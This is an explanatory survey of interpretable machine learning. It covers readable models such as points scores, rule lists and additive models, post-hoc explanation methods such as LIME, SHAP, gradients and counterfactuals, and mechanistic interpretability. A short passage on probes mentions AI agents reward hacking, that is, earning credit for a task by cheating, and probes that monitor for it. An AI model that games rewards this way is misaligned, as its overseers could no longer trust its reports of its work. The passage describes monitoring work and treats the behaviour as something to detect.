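Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who can't see the calculation may not know that, or how much to adjust for it. COMPAS also uses more than 130 inputs, which people enter by hand. If 1% of entries are wrong, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

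Rudin gives no general definition of a readable model, because what people can follow depends on the field. For data in tables, where every column already has a meaning, a readable model is usually one with few parts. The common types are points scores, small decision trees and additive models.

### Points scores

A points score is a weighted sum in which the weights are small whole numbers and most of them are zero. Rudin prints one that predicts whether the police will arrest someone within three years of release:

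| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher threshold | 1 |
| Prior arrests under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The risk for a total of s points is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s))

A 22-year-old with no prior arrests gets 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 point, so the risk is 1/(1 + e⁰), or 50%. At 25, the same person would get 0 points, and the risk would be 1/(1 + e), or 26.9%. The sum takes a few seconds and shows that a single birthday nearly halves the predicted risk, a crude feature of the score that a defence lawyer could raise in court.

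Doctors have written scores like this by hand for decades, but here a learning program called RiskSLIM chose both the items and the points. It looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimize

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + λk

Here n is the number of people in the training data, and yᵢ is 1 if the police arrested person i again and −1 if they did not. sᵢ is that person's total minus a constant (1 in the example). The sum is low when the police arrested most of the people with high totals again. k is the number of items with non-zero points, and λ is the penalty for each extra item.

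Rounding the weights of an ordinary formula would be quicker but tends to give a worse score. Trying every combination is impractical because ten candidate items with 21 possible values each allow 21¹⁰ scores, or about 17 trillion. RiskSLIM rules out most combinations without trying them and finishes in minutes when the number of items is moderate.

### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree asks a series of questions and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. In a rule list, each question either settles the case or leads to the next question. A program called CORELS found this one in data from Broward County, Florida, for arrests within two years:

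- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data and makes both kinds of mistake at similar rates.

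CORELS minimizes the share of training examples that its rule list gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the examples. A list of five rules with 20% errors scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it beats a list of eight rules with 18% errors, which scores 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26.

Older programs, such as CART from 1984, build a tree greedily, choosing at each point the question that helps most right away. This method fails on the bank's fraud check if all four kinds of customer are equally common. Asking only whether the bank's own record changed leaves both branches evenly split between matches and mismatches, and so does asking only about the card company's record. Neither question seems to help, but together they always give the right answer. Rudin complains that in many comparisons, all trees are judged by the ones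 that greedy programs find.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model, or GAM, has one curve for each input and adds up their heights:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which is the probability of "yes" when the outcome is yes or no. β₀ is a constant and fⱼ is the curve for input xⱼ. The link function g maps probabilities onto an unbounded scale, usually the logarithm of the odds. If every curve is a straight line, the result is logistic regression, the standard method in medicine and lending. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out how much curvature matters, because the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't represent.

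Even with curved functions, a GAM cannot carry out the fraud check. Leaving out the constant, the two cases without a mismatch score f₁(0) + f₂(0) and f₁(1) + f₂(1), and the two mismatches score f₁(1) + f₂(0) and f₁(0) + f₂(1). Both pairs add up to the same total, so the model can't score both mismatches above both of the other cases.

The remedy is to add a term that depends on two inputs at once, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a person can read as a coloured grid. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses a GAM with such terms, known as a GA2M. The program first fits the single-input curves, then searches for pairs of inputs that would reduce the remaining errors, and keeps only the most useful pairs.

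### Why asthma seemed to protect people

Caruana and colleagues applied this method to a problem from the mid-1990s. Researchers on an American project had set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers also tested a program that learned readable rules. One of those rules was that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

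*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals took asthma so seriously that they usually admitted these patients at once and put them in intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The data recorded what happened after treatment, but the project's aim was to identify who needed treatment. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent home the patients its care had been saving.

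The neural networks had presumably learned the same thing. The researchers knew several ways to repair that one fault, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have had unusually good care and so look safe to send home. The project therefore chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate, with an AUC of 0.77 on one dataset against 0.86 for the neural network. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.) The logistic regression had the asthma fault too, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

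Caruana and colleagues then trained a GA2M on 14,199 patients from the project, with 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The curve for heart rate revealed a different problem. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled the data entered every normal rate as zero. An expert can flatten or redraw any of these curves without changing the others.

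The readable models also learned the mistake. People reading them caught it because the rule was so surprising, and they might have missed a more plausible mistake. Correcting the curve also makes the model look worse in testing, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. A hospital that chose its model by test score alone would therefore choose the uncorrected version.

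### Why a simple model might do as well

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Rudin calls this a myth for most tabular data. The argument rests on another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

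Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the idea into a definition. For a class F of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, f* is the best model in the class, and θ is a small margin. If the loss is the share of wrong answers and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is at most one percentage point worse than the best.

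The larger the set of good models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 models are good and that 526 of the 100,000 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample of the 100,000, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%.

Semenova and colleagues admit that real simple models are not scattered at random, so they also prove a version that needs other conditions:

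- Every good complicated model must have a simple model close to it, meaning one that gives nearly the same outputs.
- A small change in a model's outputs must cause only a small change in its loss.
- The Rashomon set must be wide enough to hold many whole neighbourhoods of models. Each neighbourhood then contains a simple model, which is good because the neighbourhood lies inside the set.

The fraud check does not meet the requirement for a nearby simple model, because many neural networks get all four cases right but no GAM without pair terms does. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of the conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest an indirect check that compares several standard methods. If these methods reach about the same accuracy on a dataset, its Rashomon set is probably large and searching for a simple model is worthwhile.

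Why would the set be large so often? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, point to noise, by which they mean chance in the outcomes. Of two people with identical records leaving prison, one may find a job and the other may not. Noise shrinks the advantage of a better model. If chance reverses each outcome with probability ρ, a model that matches the underlying rule in a share a of cases predicts this share of the outcomes correctly:

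a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a

With ρ = 0.3, a model that matches the rule perfectly is right 70% of the time, and one that matches it in 95% of cases is right 68% of the time. The five-point difference in how often they match the rule becomes a two-point difference in accuracy.

Noise can also lead complicated models to fit chance patterns in the training data. Analysts who test their models on new data notice this and switch to simpler classes of models. Across 19 datasets, the team found that a larger share of the models in the simpler classes performed well, which makes it easier to find a good model that is even simpler.

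Whether a small difference in accuracy matters depends on the use. For a lender with a million applications a year, one percentage point is 10,000 decisions. A large Rashomon set has drawbacks as well as benefits for the people being assessed. Rudin observes in an interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), that a variable can be important in one good model and unimportant in another. A customer could therefore see exactly why they were refused a loan under one points score, even though they would have been approved under another that was equally accurate and readable.

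### What the comparisons found

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Rudin describes a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. An additive model predicted defaults as well as the black boxes and won a prize. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, all the methods came within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. Bigger gains came when engineers read the simple models and spotted errors in the data.

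Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The table gives each method's AUC on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset on whether patients return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
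| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The GA2M lost no accuracy on pneumonia and 0.0002 on returns to hospital. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M. But the hospital-return dataset, the larger of the two, has thousands of attributes. A person can read any one curve in a model of that size but can hardly read the whole model. By Lipton's test, which requires that a person be able to work through every calculation, it isn't transparent at all.

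Other results show a real loss of accuracy with models simple enough to read. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1 scores for seven tabular datasets. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, and gives each class equal weight.

| Dataset (abbreviated) | Best opaque model | Better of logistic regression and decision tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
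| CH | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.016 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.015 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.036 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.190 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.042 |

On three of the datasets the simple models lose less than 0.03, which many users would accept. On CO and GE they lose far more. The amount of noise in the outcomes explains part of this. The best opaque model is nearly perfect on CO, so the outcomes there can't be very noisy, and Rudin's argument gives no reason to expect simple models to match it. GE is harder to square with the argument. Every model does badly there, as one would expect with noisy outcomes, yet the simple ones do much worse than the rest.

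Rudin could fairly object that the table includes no additive model. XNNTab is a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features). It scores 0.634 on GE, almost level with the best opaque model, but its 0.878 on CO closes only about a third of the gap. Its designers call it fully interpretable, but by a looser standard than a points score meets, because a person would still need a neural network's arithmetic to compute the features.

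The choice of readable model affects both accuracy and training time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. On the 137 where the task was to predict a number, boosted additive models and a method that searches for a short equation did best, and plain linear models did worst. On the 79 with a yes-or-no answer, additive models had a slight lead and most of the others were hard to tell apart. The methods that do the most to keep a model small also took much longer to train.

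The comparison did not include black boxes, but it cites Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, as strong evidence that modern additive models need not be less accurate. Newer networks pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables, such as TabPFN, often beat boosted trees on small datasets, but the figures above do not cover them.

Rudin has proposed forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version in which the company would have to prove that no such model exists. That would be close to a ban, because nobody can search all the possible models. Rudin's weaker proposal would only require companies to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. This suits the evidence better, because the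 loss of accuracy is often negligible but occasionally large, and it can only be measured by trying a readable model.

Companies have a reason not to build simple models, because few customers would pay for three rules that fit on an index card. Rudin notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be readable if its owner published it. Rudin answers the worry that people would game a published model by arguing that a good credit score should reward only changes that make someone more creditworthy. That may work for credit, but it doesn't help the fraud check, because a fraudster can change both addresses and still commit fraud.

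### Images, speech and language

Nobody has shown that readable models can compete on images, speech or open-ended text. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, and no existing points score can transcribe speech or hold a conversation. A separate curve for each input helps a reader when the input is something like age, but not when it is the brightness of a single pixel or the air pressure at one instant of a recording, which mean nothing by themselves.

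Rudin again explains this by the level of noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so the right answer involves no chance. This explanation works for image recognition but less well for language models. Predicting the next token is very noisy because a sentence can continue in many ways, yet complicated models are still far more accurate. There seems to be no simple model that performs nearly as well, since no known class of simple models comes close to the good complicated ones.

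Some researchers have tried to make part of a neural network readable. Rudin's collaborators add a layer of prototypes to an image classifier. During training, the network selects pieces of training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. It then measures how closely each part of a new photograph resembles each prototype, and its prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports roughly the same accuracy as the original networks. A user can check the sum, but the similarity scores still come from a neural network and may depend on something the user can't see.

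A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. It first predicts concepts that people have named in advance, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, to tell 200 species of birds apart. Someone who sees that the model has got the beak shape wrong can correct that concept and see how the prediction changes. An ordinary network misidentified about 17.5% of the birds. The bottleneck model misidentified about 20% when the researchers trained both stages together and about 24% when they trained them separately. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck model did at least as well as the ordinary network.

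Someone also has to label the concepts in the training data. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that concept scores can leak information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent. For example, the difference between a score of 0.71 and 0.74 for "yellow wing" might carry information about the beak that the final step can use.

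There is no agreed list of concepts for general language. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried restricting the connections between neurons instead. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, almost all weights are normally non-zero, so each neuron affects a great many others. The team trained small transformers and forced most of their weights to stay at zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections.

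One of these models, trained on computer code, has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The steps are short enough to follow. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the network copies the opening mark's type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark.

To find such circuits, the researchers deleted as much of the model as they could while it still did the task. The resulting circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. When the team switched off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the network had not been doing the same job in parallel.

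*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. But one weight can belong to several circuits and contribute something different to each.

Gao and colleagues found that setting more of a model's weights to zero made its circuits easier to read but the model less capable. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but the team could not easily keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, while leading language models have many billions. The team also estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. That rules out replacing today's chatbots with sparse models, so the researchers have begun to train sparse models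 alongside an existing ordinary model, with simple connections that translate the activations of one into those of the other. Early results suggest that people could use the sparse model to study the ordinary one.

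## The case for explaining a trained model from outside

For speech, images and conversation, a developer who wants good results has to use an opaque model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that the outputs of such a model can still be explained. A developer can pick whichever model performs best, treat it as a black box, and explain its outputs afterwards with a separate method that works on any model.

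Their example is a program that judges whether a sentence is favourable. The vocabulary alone is too large for a short list of rules, and a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of the others. Keeping the explanation separate from the model also lets the developer adapt it to the reader. They mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. A bank could replace its model with a better one and still give its staff the kind of explanation they are used to.

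They concede that a readable model is preferable when the law demands an exact explanation, or when such a model is just as accurate. This puts them closer to Rudin than the titles of their papers suggest. But the methods they favour are still open to Rudin's objection that an explanation which differs from the model must sometimes be wrong.

### LIME: a weighted sum fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A model may be too complicated to summarize as a whole and still behave simply near a single case. LIME looks for that simple behaviour in five steps:

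1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of variants by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum with only a few non-zero terms to the recorded outputs, and present those terms as the explanation.

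The fit minimizes

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here x is the original case, z a variant, f the model and g the weighted sum. D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

Take the customer in the fraud check whose two address records have both changed, so that the input to Network A is (1, 1) and the output is 0. Removing a change turns a 1 into a 0, which gives only four variants, and LIME can use them all. If D² is the number of changes removed, the original has weight 1, each variant with one change removed has weight a = exp(−1/σ²), and the variant with both removed has weight a². The best fit, with a constant included, gives both inputs the same slope:

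w = −(1 − a)/(1 + a)

In a very wide neighbourhood, a is nearly 1, so all four cases count almost equally and the slope is close to 0, because the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 have no overall trend. The slope is −0.46 with σ = 1 and −0.96 with σ = 0.5, and it approaches −1 as the neighbourhood narrows. Nothing in the network determines which σ is right, so the slope depends on the analyst's choice.

Text poses a similar difficulty. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why a neural network classified the sentence "This is not bad" as positive, and LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad". The network was responding to the two words together, which a sum of separate word weights can't express.

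LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages on the same subjects. A developer who looked only at the test scores would have rejected a better version, trained without many of the misleading words, which scored 88.6% on the original test but 69.0% on the web pages.

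### SHAP: averaging over every order

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) treats the inputs as the workers and the model's output as the proceeds. It starts from a baseline, adds the inputs of the case one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each addition. Since the change can depend on what is already there, SHAP averages it over every possible order. For input i, the result is

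φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The factorials give the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

With two inputs there are two orders. Measured from the baseline (0, 0), Network A's output changes as follows on the way to (1, 1):

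| Order of adding | Change due to x1 | Change due to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0 to 1: +1 | 1 to 0: −1 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 to 0: −1 | 0 to 1: +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only the Shapley values have all of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the baseline output plus all the contributions equals the model's output for the case.
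- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case gets a contribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall.

The theorem does not specify what it means for an input to be absent. Instead of using a fixed baseline, an analyst can average the output over the values that the input takes in the data. If the bank's four kinds of customer are equally common, the average output is 0.5, and the customer at (1, 1) gets contributions of −0.25 and −0.25 instead of 0 and 0. The analyst must also decide whether to average over all customers or only over those who resemble this one in the inputs already added. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, the two choices give the same result only when the inputs are statistically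 independent, and real inputs seldom are.

Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's fit produces the Shapley values that SHAP uses if the analyst replaces LIME's distance weights with a particular set, which gives infinite weight to the full case and to the baseline. This version, called Kernel SHAP, works on any model. For Network A, the infinite weights force the fitted sum to equal 0 at both (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the best slopes are again 0 and 0.

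### Gradient maps

The backward pass, which calculates the slopes of the loss during training, can also calculate the slope of the output with respect to each input. At (1, 1), for example, both neurons of Network A are active, and the slope for each input is 1 − 2 = −1. For a photograph, the analyst colours each pixel by the size of its slope to make a gradient map, also called a saliency map. The backward pass requires access to the network's parameters, so this isn't a black-box method.

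A slope describes a model's behaviour only very close to the case. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but nearly all of the rise comes early, and the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. A gradient map there would therefore show the input as almost irrelevant. The integrated gradients method avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the case and multiplying by the distance travelled, which here gives the full 0.993. For Network A, the slopes are +1 on the first half of the line from (0, 0) and −1 on the second half, so the result is 0 for each input, the same as the Shapley values.

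In deep networks, the slopes can also change erratically from one input to the next. SmoothGrad averages them over many slightly noisy copies of the input, which makes the map more stable but less specific to that input.

### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the outcome

Someone refused a loan may care less about how much the model's output changes with each input than about what to do next. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling applicants, for example, that the bank refused them because their income was £30,000 and would have offered them the loan if it had been £45,000. They want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without the bank having to disclose its model.

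To find one, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered case x′ that minimizes

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the real case x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data and adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs.

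The choice of distance strongly affects whether the counterfactuals make sense. In one test, the method was applied to a network that predicts law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. A plain squared distance produced meaningless values for race, such as −0.4, although the data recorded it only as 0 or 1. When race was restricted to those two values, one student's counterfactual had a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that usually ends at 4. The suggested distance gave sensible results. For example, one black student's predicted grade would have been average if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam, which shows that the network used race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not prove that the network ignored race, because it covers only some of the factors that affect the outcome.

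For the customer at (1, 1), undoing either change alone raises the output to 1. If the program could use fractions and squared distances, it would return (0.5, 0.5) instead, which also gives 1 but describes no real customer. The method also changes each input as if the others would stay the same, but someone may have to change jobs to raise their income by £15,000.

### Four answers about one customer

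| Method | Result for Network A at (1, 1) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Slopes between 0 and −1, depending on σ | Which weighted sum best fits the outputs around this case? |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | How much of the difference from the baseline output is due to each input? |
| Gradient | −1 and −1 | How would the output respond to a tiny increase in each input? |
| Counterfactual | Set either input to 0 and the output becomes 1 | What is the smallest change that would alter the outcome? |

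All four results are correct, but a reader who confuses the questions behind them can still draw the wrong conclusion. For example, either address record can move the output by a full point, but SHAP gives both a value of zero because the effects cancel on average. A reader could wrongly take those zeros to mean that the records made no difference. The counterfactual is the most useful of the four for a customer who wants to know what would trigger a flag.

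On these four cases Network B would get the same SHAP values, LIME slopes and counterfactual, because those methods use only the outputs, which are identical. (B has no gradient at (1, 1), where both of its neurons are exactly at the bend.) Sarpong and Commey consider it desirable for models that compute the same function to get the same explanation. But this also means that none of the three methods can show which network the bank is running.

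### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees objected when methods named different inputs as the most important, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether an input had counted for or against the outcome, but they did not mind if only the numbers differed.

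The team then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets, partly by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the inputs in the same order and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants. On news texts, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On photographs divided into large patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90, but on single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, which is no better than chance.

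In a separate online study, the team showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the times it appeared in a disagreement, and gradient times input, a variant of the gradient map, only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because a doctor who did so would have dismissed an explanation in which asthma lowered the risk of death from pneumonia, although the models had learned that pattern.

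Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven followed a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, five had no way of deciding, and only two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better. The sample is small, but the answers show no sign of an accepted procedure.

Sarpong and Commey expect disagreement because the methods calculate different quantities, and they ask researchers to report their baselines and other choices. Such reporting would explain a disagreement like the one over Network A, but it helps less when a bank has to give a customer one list of reasons. On a credit dataset, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but LIME's top input, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh for SHAP. According to the study, averaging the two rankings produces a third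 that neither method supports.

Using only one method does not remove the problem either. LIME draws its variants at random, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found its results 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeats than SHAP's. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used only SHAP and still got different explanations from different types of model that made the same predictions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would save users some confusion, but methods that agree can still all be misleading.

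### Where people use them, and what they cost

Financial firms use these methods widely. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms. Among those using AI, 81% used some method of explanation, 72% ranked inputs by their general importance, and 64% used SHAP. In biology and medicine, *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) describes SHAP as one of the most used methods for explaining predictions.

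European law now gives lenders a reason to consider counterfactuals. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Court of Justice case, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The scoring firm would say little more than that it had given certain personal data equal weight. The Court ruled that such a firm must explain which data it used and how, and that merely handing over the algorithm is not enough. It also said that it could be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result.

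The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need for one explanation:

| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | One forward and one backward pass through the network |
| Integrated gradients | One of each for every step along the line, often several hundred |
| LIME | One run of the model per variant, often thousands |
| Exact Shapley values | Up to 2ⁿ combinations for n inputs |
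| TreeSHAP | Time proportional to trees × leaves × depth² |
| Counterfactual | A new search for each case, often from several starting points |

Seven inputs have only 128 combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so Kernel SHAP tries a sample. TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees to calculate the values efficiently. That suits finance, where boosted trees were the most common type of model in the Bank of England's survey. The time LIME takes depends largely on how fast the model runs. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for one image classified by a large neural network.

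### Language models

To use these methods on a language model, an analyst has to decide what counts as an input and as the output. The inputs can be the tokens, sentences or documents in the prompt. A token can't be increased slightly, so gradient methods calculate a slope for each number in the list that represents it in the network, then combine the slopes into one score.

One output to explain is the probability of the answer the model has already given. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this probability, and is essentially LIME for documents supplied with a question. It removes sentences at random, measures how probable the original answer remains, and fits a weighted sum with few non-zero terms to show which sentences supported the answer. *TokenSHAP* (Goldshmidt and Horovicz, 2024) instead has the model answer shortened prompts and estimates Shapley values from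 how similar the new answers are to the original. This also works when a company does not reveal probabilities, but the model has to write a full new answer for every sampled combination of tokens.

Removing words can leave broken text unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for that text may be little evidence of how it processed the original. Analysts can reduce this problem by removing whole sentences, but this makes the explanation coarser. The methods also measure only the influence of what is in the prompt. If a model answers a history question from what it learned in training, the methods can show which words of the question mattered, but not where the fact came from or how the network retrieved it.

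## The case for taking neural networks apart

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can't distinguish Network A from Network B because they use only the outputs. An engineer with access to the fraud check's neurons can distinguish them in one experiment, by holding the second neuron at zero and running all four customers through. Network A then outputs 2 instead of 0 for the customer with two changed records and gives the correct output for the others. Network B gives the correct output for that customer but misses the one for whom only the card company's record changed.

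Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the parts of a network that nobody designed by hand, work out what each part does, and test their answers by interfering with the parts. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that this couldn't be done, and names Chris Olah as one of the first to attempt it systematically. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares the work to biology, because a simple training procedure produces intricate networks much as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. If researchers can find the steps a network has learned, people could have what Creel calls functional transparency without giving up the accuracy of a large model.

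### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to find out whether they contain a certain piece of information. The researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activations at one layer, and fits

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant, so w · a + b is a weighted sum like the one inside a neuron. The function σ maps this sum to a number between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present.

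On Network A, a probe for "both records changed" works perfectly, since the second neuron is active only for those customers. A probe for "only the card company's record changed" can't work, because both kinds of mismatch produce the same activations. On Network B, the second probe works and the first can't.

A probe can also detect information that the network does not use. Subtracting Network A's second activation from its first gives 0 for the customer with no changes and 1 for the other three, so a probe can detect whether anything changed at all. But the probe does this subtraction itself, and Network A has no step that works out the result. A successful probe therefore shows only that the information is available at that layer.

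Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Emergent World Representations* by adding an intervention. They trained a network on move lists from the board game Othello, and their probes recovered the positions of the pieces, although the training data contained no boards. When they altered the activations so that the probes detected a different board position, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that position.

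A trained probe takes very little compute to run, which makes it useful for monitoring. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for detecting reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns credit for a task by cheating. The company says the probes can do this in real time and at scale.

### Ablation and activation patching

Holding a neuron at zero, as in the fraud check, is called ablation. It shows what a network cannot do without a given part. But other parts may take over the missing part's function, which makes it look less important than it is. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they switched off the components that copied the name "Mary" to the end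 of the sentence, other components that had contributed little before did some of the copying instead.

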